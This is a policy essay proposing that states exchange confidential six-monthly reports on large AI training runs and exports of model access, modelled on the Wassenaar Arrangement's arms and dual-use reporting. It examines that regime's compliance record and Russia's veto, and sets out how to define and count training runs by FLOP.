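# The Wassenaar Arrangement's six-monthly reports as a model for disclosing frontier AI training and deployment between states

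## The proposal and the five premises it rests on

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that coordinate their controls on exports of conventional arms and dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It began work in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, a Cold War body whose members restricted sales to communist states. Its members include the United States, Russia, India, Japan, South Korea and every European Union country except Cyprus, but not China. According to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, members tell each other every six months which conventional arms they have delivered to non-members, in eight categories from battle tanks to small arms. They keep these reports confidential, and nobody verifies them. The Arrangement is politically binding, meaning that governments have promised to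 follow it but no court can make them. It also has no formal mechanism to enforce compliance, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile, *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Even so, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), by the Japanese ambassador in the chair, reports that members continued to share information about arms transfers that year, with Russia and Ukraine both still in the group.

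States could in principle use the same method for artificial intelligence. At fixed intervals and without inspectors, governments would tell each other about the large AI systems that developers on their territory had trained, and which of those systems people abroad could use. Much of the difficulty is in seemingly clerical questions, such as what counts as one system, which official knows about it and who can read the reports.

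### The terms

Developers make an AI model in a training run, a computation in which thousands of chips process an enormous amount of data and gradually adjust the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model responds, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes FLOP from FLOPS, the number of operations a chip or cluster performs each second.

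According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), 10²⁶ FLOP had emerged by mid-2025 as a standard trigger for extra scrutiny. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many operations. Ten thousand such chips running without pause would need a little under four months.

A frontier model is, roughly, one of the most capable general-purpose models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines frontier systems as highly capable, general-purpose ones that could have capabilities dangerous to global security. "Frontier" can mean either the best current models or all models above a fixed threshold. The choice matters for reporting because more and more models pass a fixed threshold as the technology improves.

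Deploying a trained model, either inside the developer's company or for outside customers, takes far less hardware than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, also estimates that the weights of the top open models, which anyone may download, take up about one terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive.

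Most customers get model access rather than the weights, meaning that they use the model over a network while the developer keeps the only copies. Governments care about this difference because a supplier can cut off access but cannot recall weights that someone has already copied. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes how the US government briefly suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American developer Anthropic that find and help to fix software vulnerabilities. The suspension confirmed European worries about depending on American AI. Supplying model access across borders therefore already raises some of the same political concerns as supplying arms.

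### What a return would contain

Under the proposal, each participating government would send the others a two-part report every six months. One part would list the large training runs that developers on its territory had carried out. The other would list exports of model access and any transfers of weights to recipients abroad.

An entry for a training run could be a single line giving the developer, the start and end dates, the size in FLOP and the location of the data centre. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists the dates, FLOP and location among the details a company could disclose before a run begins. Belfield argues that the burden would be small because the company must already know them to plan the run. The full list also includes a description of the training data, the capability level the company expects, how it will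 monitor the model during training, the ownership and energy source of the computing cluster, the security precautions, and who will test the model and for how long.

Belfield was writing about what companies tell the public and their own governments. A return between states would pass some of this information to other governments, but probably not all of it. Belfield would share the details of a company's security measures only with trusted actors such as the home government, since publishing them could show an attacker where the weaknesses are, and a government seems unlikely to send them to a rival.

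*Domestic frontier AI regulation* estimated that only a few companies were capable of frontier training runs and that each did one or two a year. At that rate, even the United States' return would be at most a page long, though the rate depends heavily on what counts as a separate run.

The form comes straight from Wassenaar. The content does not fit quite so neatly:

| | Wassenaar arms exchange | AI return |
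| --- | --- | --- |
| What a state lists | Deliveries of conventional arms in eight categories | Training runs above an agreed size, and exports of model access or weights |
| Activity at home | Outside the exchange | Included, since training usually happens at home |
| Interval | Six months | Six months |
| Readers | The other members, in confidence | The other participating governments, in confidence |
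| Verification | None | None |

The second row departs from the Wassenaar model. In the arms exchange, members report what they deliver to non-members, but not how many tanks they have built for their own armies. A training run is more like building a tank than selling one, so only the export half of the AI return has a direct counterpart in the arms exchange. Some of that half may more closely match the Arrangement's separate reports on dual-use items, which include notices of refused export licences.

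### Why states might want one

A government that does not know what a rival is building may overestimate it and rush its own programme to match something that does not exist, or underestimate it and be surprised by a dangerous system. Belfield describes the domestic version of this problem. Governments used to learn of a powerful new model from the company's blog post, which left them scrambling and could have pushed them into overreaction and "miscalibrated clampdowns". Barnett argues that when rival states share information about their AI development, each can better judge whether the other is approaching something catastrophically dangerous. They would need that judgement to decide when to hold back together.

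Accurate news can alarm governments as well as reassure them. A state that learns it has fallen behind may speed up its AI development. The argument is only that governments would make fewer mistakes, not that they would feel safer.

To fill in a common form, states also have to agree on what its terms mean. Wassenaar members argued for years before adding small arms to their reporting categories in December 2003, but every member now uses the agreed heading. AI diplomacy has few such headings. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, on US-China talks, argues that each side needs institutions that can speak the same language and define risk thresholds. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, makes a similar case for AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The British and American institutes, Thurnherr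 argues, should by default discuss with their foreign counterparts how to define an AI incident, including how much damage it takes and what it means for an AI system to "cause" it. Settling such questions early would make a later reporting system easier to build.

Six-monthly reporting would also require less of states than a binding agreement can, because it would not ban or delay any training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, shows how much more a binding agreement can require. Its parties would ban training runs above one threshold. They would report every run above a lower threshold to an international body before it began, and the run could go ahead only with explicit approval from inspectors.

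Several writers on US-China relations want to start at about that level. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regularly sharing information on model risks and rules out negotiating mutual concessions; red lines might follow once the two sides have rebuilt some trust. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) goes further and argues that, for now, agreeing on the same safety measures matters far less than each country getting better at building AI safely. It wants information channels that help both do so. The two governments took a small step in this direction in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported.

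Even a modest exchange has drawbacks. Belfield notes that companies may regard training dates and FLOP as commercially sensitive, because competitors could infer release dates and spending from them. Thurnherr worries that companies may tell their own governments less, where the law does not compel them, if their secrets are passed on to other states, and that every additional reader raises the chance of a leak. Thurnherr therefore proposes sorting information by risk. States would share standards and definitions by default, decide case by case on capability forecasts, and either withhold weights and knowledge of a company's development process or share them only with close allies. A report that gave the size of a training run would disclose much less than one that forecast what the model could do, but readers would also learn less from it about the danger.

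### Who has come near the idea

No government or scholar appears to have set out the full proposal. Its parts exist in separate places, and most people who wrote about them wanted something stronger.

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied Wassenaar as one of five precedents for international agreements on AI, alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency, the START treaties on nuclear arms, the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention. They describe Wassenaar as a system of regular information exchange and policy coordination without formal powers of inspection or enforcement, and they do not recommend copying it as it stands. Their main lesson from the five cases is that verification (testing a state's report against evidence the state does not control) "will likely be a necessary foundation for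 any international agreement" on AI.

Al Ramiah and colleagues are somewhat more positive about Wassenaar, calling it "a potential foundation for early-stage alignment" where binding agreements are not yet politically feasible. But they are designing a way to halt large training runs, and they mainly want to use Wassenaar's shared control lists, which they would adapt to AI chips. They say that voluntary measures will not be enough, and that any arrangement like Wassenaar would have to become much stronger.

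*The Closing Window* comes closest to the proposal. Barnett worked on both this paper and the 2024 study. Its diplomatic recommendations, made chiefly with the United States and China in mind, include "reciprocal sharing of information about AI development", such as the locations of major data centres and updates on the capabilities of companies' internal models. The sharing is meant to lay diplomatic foundations for a later verification regime and to help each state assess how close its rivals are to a catastrophically dangerous system. The recommendation is one paragraph long. It specifies no interval, threshold or list of reportable events, and it does not mention exports.

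Other work has concentrated on restriction and verification. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals related to international AI agreements. Four set thresholds above which states would prohibit, license or monitor activity, and the other four deal mainly with verification. The voluntary return therefore takes its form from Wassenaar, many of its entries from Belfield and its diplomatic purpose from Barnett.

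### The five premises

The strong version of the case for the return depends on five claims. A weaker version could hold with fewer of them. For instance, if officials can count training runs but not exports of access, states could still exchange the first half of the form.

1. The events can be defined and counted. Officials in two capitals who look at the same computation must agree on whether it belongs in the return, and on whether it is one training run or three. The same goes for exports of model access, where the "delivery" may be a password and a monthly bill.

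2. Governments know about them. A state can report an arms delivery because the exporter normally had to apply for a licence, which leaves a file in a ministry. For AI, some law, contract or habit of disclosure has to put the equivalent facts in front of an official, including facts about models that a company uses only internally.

3. The right states would get the reports in time to use them. The right states are those that would otherwise act on a bad guess, and the United States and China head any such list. What counts as "in time" depends on the use. A return meant to inform next year's talks can arrive months after the event, and a warning about an imminent release cannot.

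4. States would report without compulsion. They would have to do so when the return is dull and the official who compiles it has other work, and also when it contains something they would rather keep quiet.

5. The reports would be believed enough to matter without verification. "Enough" is the important word here. Transparency means giving others information whether or not they can check it, and a reader may learn something from a report without trusting it completely. It has to move the reader's estimate of what the other state is doing, which requires that a state with something to hide would find it harder, or at least riskier, to file the same return as a state with nothing to hide. This premise also pulls against the fourth, because the entries that cost a state least to disclose are often those that would tell a rival least.

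## What Wassenaar members tell each other, and how reliably

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have exchanged reports since November 1996, but most of that practice is secret, which limits what anyone designing an AI return can learn from it. The rules are public in full, but the best evidence on whether members follow them is an American audit from 2002, which the Arrangement's secretariat disputed.

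The rules come from a founding text called the Initial Elements, which members adopted in July 1996 and have amended several times since. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) reprints the text as it stood in July 2014. In it, members declare that they want to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of weapons by making the arms trade more transparent. Roughly, they want to notice when a country outside the group buys more than it seems to need, which explains most of the reporting rules.

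### Arms deliveries

Under section VI of the Initial Elements, each entry in the six-monthly arms return should give the quantity, the recipient state, and the model and type of weapon. For missiles and missile launchers, members may leave out the model and type, so the return might show only how many a country received.

The eight categories of arms, set out in Appendix 3, have mostly physical definitions. A battle tank weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and has a main gun of at least 75 mm. A warship displaces at least 150 tonnes, or less if it can launch missiles or torpedoes with a range of at least 25 km. Two officials with the same data sheet should nearly always agree on whether a weapon counts. Members have still adjusted the thresholds, which were 750 tonnes for warships until 2002 and 100 mm for some artillery until 2003. The categories also have gaps, since the missile category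 excludes ground-to-air missiles and only portable ones are covered elsewhere, under small arms and light weapons.

The exchange leaves out members' trade with each other, as well as their own stocks and factories. Ukraine is a founding member, so the reports don't cover the tanks and artillery that other members have sent it since 2022. They also leave out imports. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, describes clear evidence of banned arms exports from North Korea to Russia during 2025. Those weapons would not appear in any report, because North Korea is not a member and Russia reports only what it delivers.

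An AI return that copied the arms exchange's exemption for trade between members would omit model access sold to other participants. If Germany took part and Brazil did not, the American return would list access sold to Brazil but not access sold to Germany. States could fix this by dropping the exemption. Rival states would still be reporting on themselves in the training half of the return, which has no counterpart in the arms exchange.

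### Dual-use goods

Members share a long list of dual-use goods, and two shorter lists identify the sensitive and very sensitive items on it. The reporting rules for these goods, in sections II and V, cover both licences and shipments. An exporter of a listed item normally asks its government for a licence, and if the government refuses, it tells other members in a denial notice. The table shows the dual-use notices alongside the arms return.

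| Event | When members report it | What the others learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arms delivered to a non-member | Every six months | Quantity, recipient state, model and type (except for missiles) |
| Licence refused for an ordinary dual-use item | Twice a year, in aggregate | Destination, item, number of licences and units, reason |
| Licence refused for a sensitive item | Preferably within 30 days, at most 60 | Item, quantity, names and addresses of buyers and middlemen, stated use, reason |
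| Licence granted, or transfer made, for a sensitive item | Twice a year, in aggregate | Item, quantity, destination country |
| Licence granted for a sensitive sale that another member refused in the past three years | Preferably within 30 days, at most 60 | That the approval took place (the text lists no further contents) |

Members report refusals in far more detail than approvals. A denial notice for a sensitive item names the buyer to warn other members, while an entry for an approved sale gives only the country. If one member refuses to sell a laser to a company it suspects of working for an army, it could see from another member's half-yearly figures that some lasers went to the same country, but not whether that company got one.

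The last row of the table covers this case, which officials call undercutting. Suppose the first government refuses the sale on 1 March. It has until 30 April to tell the others. The company applies to a second government, which approves the sale on 1 April without knowing about the refusal. When the denial notice arrives, the second government has until 31 May to tell everyone what it approved. The laser may already have been shipped by then, even though both governments followed the rules.

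Three similar export control groups try to prevent this with "no undercut" policies, according to *Nonproliferation* (2002), an audit by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), an investigative arm of Congress. Members of these groups, which cover nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological exports, must consult the government that refused a sale before approving a similar one. Wassenaar members need only report the approval afterwards.

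Members also share information about countries outside the group, such as which projects there worry them, how far each project has come, what technology it still lacks, and which companies buy for it. This "general information exchange" has no fixed form or deadline. It is probably the closest the Arrangement comes to an exchange about what somebody's technology can do, rather than how many units crossed a border.

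### What a member has promised

The Initial Elements seem to contradict themselves on whether members have to share any information. In section II, members undertake to exchange information "on a voluntary basis", but two paragraphs later they "agree to notify transfers and denials". In an official description from 1998, members described some of these reports as required. On the *About Us* page of the current Wassenaar website, the secretariat also writes that states "are required to report" arms transfers and certain dual-use transfers and refusals every six months.

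Reporting is voluntary in law, because the Arrangement is only politically binding, but required in the sense that every member has promised to file a minimum set of notices on a timetable. Anything above the minimum is optional, and section II invites extra notifications from "those wishing to do so". The Arms Control Association calls the whole set "voluntary information exchanges", which is fair, though a member that stopped filing would be breaking a political promise.

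A member that broke its commitment to report would face very few formal consequences, since the Initial Elements contain no procedure for expelling a member. Governments could easily start a similar system of reports on AI, because they could commit to it without ratifying a treaty, but they would have to rely on embarrassment and diplomatic pressure to keep it going.

Under a separate principle, national discretion, each member alone decides whether to allow an export, and one member's refusal does not oblige others to refuse. By contrast, members of COCOM, the Arrangement's Cold War predecessor, could veto each other's exports. Wassenaar members also exercise discretion over the lists themselves. They agree to control every listed item, but according to a footnote, Russia and Ukraine regard the list as a reference for choosing what to control. The United States exempted many computers well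 above the agreed performance threshold from licensing.

Members make all joint decisions by consensus, including admitting new members and changing the reporting categories. Any one of the 42 members can therefore block changes to the categories, however outdated they become.

The last clause, one of the broadest, covers confidentiality. Members treat the information they exchange as privileged diplomatic communications, and this confidentiality extends to any use they make of it and any discussion among them. Outsiders have no right to know even whether a particular government filed a report.

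### Reports as a by-product of licensing

Most of the facts in a Wassenaar return are already in a ministry's files, because exporters had to apply for licences. In 2015 the members adopted advice on how to turn those files into reports. The secretariat reprinted it in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018). Under this advice, licensing officers should pass data to whoever compiles the return, following a written procedure and with reminders before each deadline. They should also mark applications as reportable or not, collect each fact once even if several reports need it, and train a second person in case the first one leaves.

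This makes reporting easy, which probably helps explain why a voluntary scheme has lasted. It also means the reports leave out whatever the licensing system doesn't record.

An export licence does not show that the goods were delivered. A company may receive permission to export a hundred units and ship sixty. For conventional arms, the Initial Elements specify that members report deliveries. For approved sales of sensitive dual-use goods, members may report either licences issued or transfers made, and the 2015 advice suggests only that they note which they have used. Adding two members' figures together could therefore mean adding permissions to shipments.

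Exports that need no individual licence create another gap. American law allows some controlled goods to leave under a licence exception, so the government receives no application for them. The United States fills the gap by requiring exporters to report certain sales. *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, an American guide for exporters archived in 2008, cites a section of the export regulations that sets out this requirement. A companion page, *Non-Graphic Version Type of Reporting Required Chart*, takes exporters through the requirement question by question, starting with whether the item is controlled for national security reasons and is leaving under an exception.

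The third blind spot is the "informal denial". GAO's auditors heard that several governments, including those of Australia, France and Japan, discouraged companies from applying for licences they would probably not get. No licence is formally refused, so the other members receive no notice, and the would-be buyer can try elsewhere with no denial on record.

The American post-export report is the more useful precedent for AI. Governments that do not license training runs would have no licensing records to copy from, so they would have to create a reporting duty specifically to collect the information they share with other states. AI reporting would therefore not automatically be as easy as Wassenaar reporting.

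### The audit of 2002

GAO's auditors examined four export control groups, including Wassenaar, from August 2001 to September 2002. They reviewed lists of denial notices for all four groups and of approvals for Wassenaar. They also interviewed officials from eight foreign governments and met the heads of the secretariat in Vienna. Several governments, including Russia's, answered questions in writing.

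In data from 1997 to 2001, Wassenaar members submitted denial notices on schedule only about 36% of the time, and about half of members did not report on time. Those were the Arrangement's first five years, when most reporting was on paper.

The secretariat objected that any analysis would be flawed until staff had entered all the notices into a new database, work they expected to finish early in 2003. GAO published the objection but kept the 36% figure. The figure also calls for some caution because GAO wrote that the export control groups did not keep data in a form that allowed its auditors to work out reporting times. The 36% is probably best taken as a sign that lateness was common in the early years, and it does not measure how punctual members are now.

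Some reporting problems could be fixed with better technology. Before most members began using the electronic system in January 2002, reports reached Vienna in various formats, with entries that were hard to compare. The new forms had fields that officials had to fill in correctly before submitting, and governments could post a refusal almost as soon as they issued it. Other problems had little to do with technology. American officials said that their government reported a refusal only after the exporter had finished or given up an appeal, so the report could miss the deadline.

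How much a late report mattered depended on how quickly the buyer could find another supplier. The chair of one of the four groups told the auditors that even a month's delay gave a country more than enough time to do so. By that standard, the 60-day limit was too long. The half-yearly figures took longer still. According to an older summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), members exchanged them in April and October, each time covering the previous six months. GAO put the deadline for aggregate refusals at 90 days after the period ended, so a refusal in the first week of a period could take about nine months to reach the other members even if everyone met the deadline.

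Completeness was harder to judge than punctuality. Three countries accounted for 66% of the 951 refusal notices across all four groups, and between 45% and 65% of members, depending on the group, had never reported a refusal. Some of those members may have had nothing to report because they received few applications or refused none. Others may have turned companies away informally or not bothered to report refusals. GAO could not tell which, because it had no access to other countries' licensing files. This would be less of a problem with AI reports from the leading countries, because every reader would know that something was missing if the United States or China filed a blank one.

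Governments can also choose to leave out refusals, because Wassenaar members have to report one only if their reasons for it are relevant to the Arrangement's purposes, and each member judges that for itself. GAO found a similar problem in the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological exports. Since 1996 the United States had not told the group about 27 refusals of items on its list, 15 of them for chemicals that could be ingredients of toxic agents. The State Department explained that it had refused the licences for reasons other than preventing chemical and biological weapons. The group's secretariat thought the United States should have reported them anyway. Many companies would benefit from a similarly narrow reading of "relevant" in an AI return.

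US officials told GAO that Wassenaar members pooled their figures on approvals so heavily that nobody could use them to identify undercutting, or even to establish which items had gone to which recipients. An earlier GAO report, from April 2002, found that approvals for semiconductor manufacturing equipment were of little practical use for judging what the importing country could make.

The State Department was less concerned, replying that GAO had found no shortcomings "of nonproliferation significance" and that the broader exchanges about front companies and buying patterns mattered more than licence data. It did not necessarily see value in sharing information on approvals. GAO pointed out that only days earlier a senior State Department official had called for members to share more of it.

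The department's argument was reasonable, since a late notice in a well-understood form may matter less than a frank conversation about a smuggling network. But it weakens the case for copying the forms, because it implies that the structured half of the exchange, which an AI return would imitate, was the less useful half. Neither side could show which exports the reports had stopped. GAO found that neither the groups nor the governments it contacted had set criteria for measuring effectiveness. A former head of the Wassenaar secretariat told GAO that there had been "no spectacular results", though things would be worse without the Arrangement.

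### What has come out since

No outside audit with comparable access appears to have followed. According to NTI, the Arrangement conducts a wide-ranging review of itself every four years, including one that concluded in December 2007. But members keep their deliberations confidential, so outsiders learn little from these reviews. According to GAO, the 1999 review had produced many proposals for improvement but no evaluation of whether the Arrangement worked.

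The 2015 advice on compiling returns weakly suggests that some members were not complying, since they presumably would not otherwise have agreed on deadline reminders "in order to improve compliance". But officials wrote the advice for several reporting schemes at once, so it may reflect compliance with the others as much as with Wassenaar.

Outsiders therefore do not know how many members file each half-year, how late they are, or whether any government has refused a sale because of what it read. Even GAO, working for Congress, had to request documents through the State Department and waited months for many of them. Its breakdown of denial notices omitted the names of other countries because they were classified.

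An AI reporting scheme that copied the whole confidentiality clause would have the same weakness. Participating governments would know whether the others were filing, but parliaments, researchers and the companies supplying the data would not. One compromise is to keep the entries secret but publish how many states filed on time. The Wassenaar chair's statement on 2025 does not give this number.

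### Russia's veto and the ways around it

In 2002, several experts told GAO that Russia had blocked attempts to put more information in denial notices and to make deliveries of small arms more transparent. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the dispute has mainly concerned the control lists. According to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025), Russia has vetoed new dual-use listings since that year, effectively stalling progress.

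Members have to notify each other only about listed items. If they can't agree to list a type of quantum computer, a government that refuses to export one has no duty to tell the others, though it can still volunteer the information.

The war has also exposed an awkward feature of denial notices, which cover refused exports to non-members. Because Russia is a member, a government that refuses to sell it a sensitive component need not send a notice. Under the same rules, Russia and the other members receive notices about non-members, including the names of suspect buyers. Because the exchanges are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether all members still send these notices as the rules provide.

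Wassenaar members still update their control lists, so "stalled" is slightly too strong a word for the lists as a whole. At the plenary in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025, the Wassenaar Arrangement reported updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and ceramic composites, among others. Members also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance. Russia and its opponents can evidently still agree on technical updates, and SIPRI also describes incremental updates, alongside additions that were blocked.

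Some governments have looked for ways to work without Russia, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one". WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024), drawing on an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, traces the discussions to a US-EU meeting in January 2024. Officials considered excluding Russia or carrying on without it. The analysts saw little chance of exclusion, since Russia would not vote for its own removal and values its membership, partly because of the veto. American officials had also seen an advantage in the consensus rule, telling GAO in 2002 that it could block proposals the United States opposed.

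Like-minded states instead began adopting the blocked controls themselves. Several EU countries were the first to do so, through national lists. *EU updates dual-use control list*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden, and warns that the wording of such lists may differ. The EU wanted a single list, but according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), the European Commission considered itself unable to create uniform controls independently of the international groups, except on surveillance technology.

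The European Commission used the Arrangement itself as the legal route for adding the new controls to the EU's common list. Its note explaining the change (European Commission, 2025) blamed Russia's behaviour for the difficulty of reaching agreement. The note also recorded that on 23 May 2025 the member states had told the Commission they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". EU law lets the Commission update the list to reflect such commitments. Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026) explains that the Commission treated the new controls as Wassenaar commitments even though Russia had kept them off the Wassenaar lists.

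The Commission adopted the update on 8 September 2025 and, according to the University of Liège (2025), published it on 14 November. It covered quantum computers, semiconductor manufacturing equipment and advanced computing chips, among other things. Britain scheduled broadly matching controls for 16 December.

The EU did much the same in 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported on 14 September that the Commission was adding more chipmaking equipment and computing circuits to the EU's export controls. The update combined decisions that Wassenaar and two other groups reached in 2025 with further commitments that EU states had accepted within Wassenaar. The update took effect on 20 November, the day after publication, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the software vendor AEB.

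Wassenaar's experience with consensus is fairly discouraging for an AI return. The tonnage that defines a warship can stay the same for decades, but a threshold for large training runs may need revising every year or two, and any one participant could block the revision. Wassenaar's critics got around the veto because a government can restrict its own exporters without anyone's permission. With reporting, a group of willing states could agree on a better form and exchange it among themselves, but they could not make the state that had blocked it fill it in.

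Members were due to mark the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary at the December 2026 plenary in Vienna, chaired by South Korea. No statement of the plenary's outcomes appeared to be public by 5 December.

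## Defining a training run that a state could report

A training run, like a tank built for a country's own army, involves no transfer, so it has no counterpart in Wassenaar's exchange of information on arms. Members do ask about weapons production in other countries, though not in their own. In 1998 they adopted a list of questions for judging whether a country was accumulating too many weapons, including why the country wants more of them, "either through import or national production".

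A training run involves no transfer, so the event to be reported is harder to define. A delivery has a date, but a training run lasts for weeks or months, and a developer may pause it, restart it or never formally end it. A foreign buyer also has its own record of a delivery, whereas usually only the developer has a complete record of a training run. Counting training runs is more like counting new tank designs than counting tanks, because a developer can run one set of weights as thousands of copies or never use it.

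### Tonnes and FLOP

Wassenaar defines a battle tank as a self-propelled armoured fighting vehicle with high cross-country mobility and a minimum weight and gun calibre. States could likewise combine a description with a number by defining a reportable training run as the computation that produces a general-purpose AI model and uses at least 10²⁶ FLOP.

A tank's weight and the total FLOP used to train a model are both proxies for what the tank or model can do, which is harder to measure. Anyone with the tank can weigh it, but nobody can determine the FLOP total from the finished model's weights. Officials would have to rely on the developer's logs or an estimate.

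The usual estimate of a training run's total FLOP (C) is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, which is 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more, so the total is about 6 operations per parameter per token.

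Take a model with 2 × 10¹¹ active parameters, trained on 4 × 10¹³ tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

"Active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. If this model had ten times as many total parameters as active ones, an official who put the total into the formula would get 4.8 × 10²⁶, ten times the correct figure.

Officials can also estimate the figure from the hardware. If the developer used 20,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and kept them at 40% of capacity on average, the chips would reach 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about 70 days. An official who forgot the 40% would get 1.2 × 10²⁶ and report a run that was less than half the threshold. The form therefore has to specify that the figure is the number of operations performed, not the number the chips could have performed.

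### Adding up the stages

The 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the example covers only pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then usually train the model further in stages called post-training. In one stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the developer's software adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely.

If the reinforcement learning takes another 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total is 1.08 × 10²⁶, just above the threshold, although neither stage reaches it alone. The government then has something to report only if it adds the stages together.

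The definition should add together the compute used in successive stages of training, because they produce one model. The European Commission (2025) describes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP as a cumulative amount of computation. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national databases of frontier models, and would likewise have developers register the compute they used in training, retraining and post-training.

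But a rule to add the stages still leaves room for disagreement about what to count within each stage. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates attempts, using about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and the developer then trains on them, using about 6. If the developer trains on every token once, generating the attempts accounts for a quarter of the stage's computation, or 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could leave this out on the grounds that generating answers is not training, and without lying calculate a total of 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and file nothing. The rule should probably count all computation whose results feed into the final weights, including the computation used to generate text for the model's own training.

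### Hard cases

Suppose the same developer does 60% of the computation in France and 40% in Sweden. If each government counts only the computation on its own territory, France counts 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Sweden counts 4.3 × 10²⁵, and neither reports the run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats distributed training as a serious problem for monitoring, since data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. If the developer's home government is honest, it can fill this reporting gap simply by reporting the whole run and naming the countries that hosted it.

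That rule also covers companies that train models abroad. If a Japanese company rents chips in a Malaysian data centre, Japan reports the run. Officials would need to agree on what "home" means, because Google DeepMind, for example, is based in London but owned by an American company. The rule fails when the home state does not take part in the exchange. Malaysia could report the run instead, but its officials might know only that a customer had rented some chips.

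Compute is harder to count for models with open weights. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and uses another 5 × 10²⁴ to adapt it. If the company includes the original training in its count, the adapted version is above the threshold, and so is every hobbyist's version of the same model. If it counts only its own work, the adapted version is far below.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by a research group that tracks AI models, counts only new training runs. It treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. This keeps minor variants out of the count, but Epoch AI concedes that some variants could be significant. R1, which drew worldwide attention in January 2025, would have had no entry of its own. Epoch AI also describes an alternative from early discussions of the EU's rules,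 under which an adapted model would count separately if the changes significantly modified its risk. That test is closer to what governments care about, but officials could easily disagree about whether a model meets it.

A workable compromise is for a developer to add up the compute from all its own training stages. A developer that builds on another's model would count only the compute it adds and name the model it started from. Affiliated companies would have to count as one developer. Otherwise, one subsidiary could do the pre-training in the example and another the reinforcement learning, and both would stay below 10²⁶.

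The definition excludes most distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, and no threshold based on computation handles distillation well. Suppose the smaller model has 2 × 10¹⁰ parameters and learns from 10¹³ tokens that the model in the example generated. Training takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and generating the tokens takes another 4 × 10²⁴, for a total of about a twentieth of the 10²⁶ threshold. Officials could bring the total above the threshold only by including the larger model's own training, and then every model distilled from it would qualify.

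A developer may abandon a run after it crosses the threshold, for example by stopping at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP when it had planned to use 3 × 10²⁶. Reports should include such runs because developers save copies of the weights throughout training, so an abandoned run may have left a usable model. States should report a run once it crosses the threshold and update its status in the next return. Outside trackers already do something similar. Epoch AI listed Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth while it was still in training, with a preliminary estimate of 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

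Experiments raise the opposite problem. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, AI companies use a lot of computation to test training methods before committing to a long and expensive run. A hundred experiments of 10²⁴ FLOP each add up to 10²⁶ FLOP without producing a large model. Governments could reasonably leave experiments out, as long as readers remember that the return then understates a company's total computation.

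Under rules like these, two officials with the same logs would usually agree on whether to report a run and how many runs there had been. The rules would take several pages, whereas a tank can be defined in one sentence, and they would still miss distilled models. The premise that officials can define and count the events therefore mostly holds for training.

### How many entries there would be

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it could not rule out. Only two had estimates above 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶.

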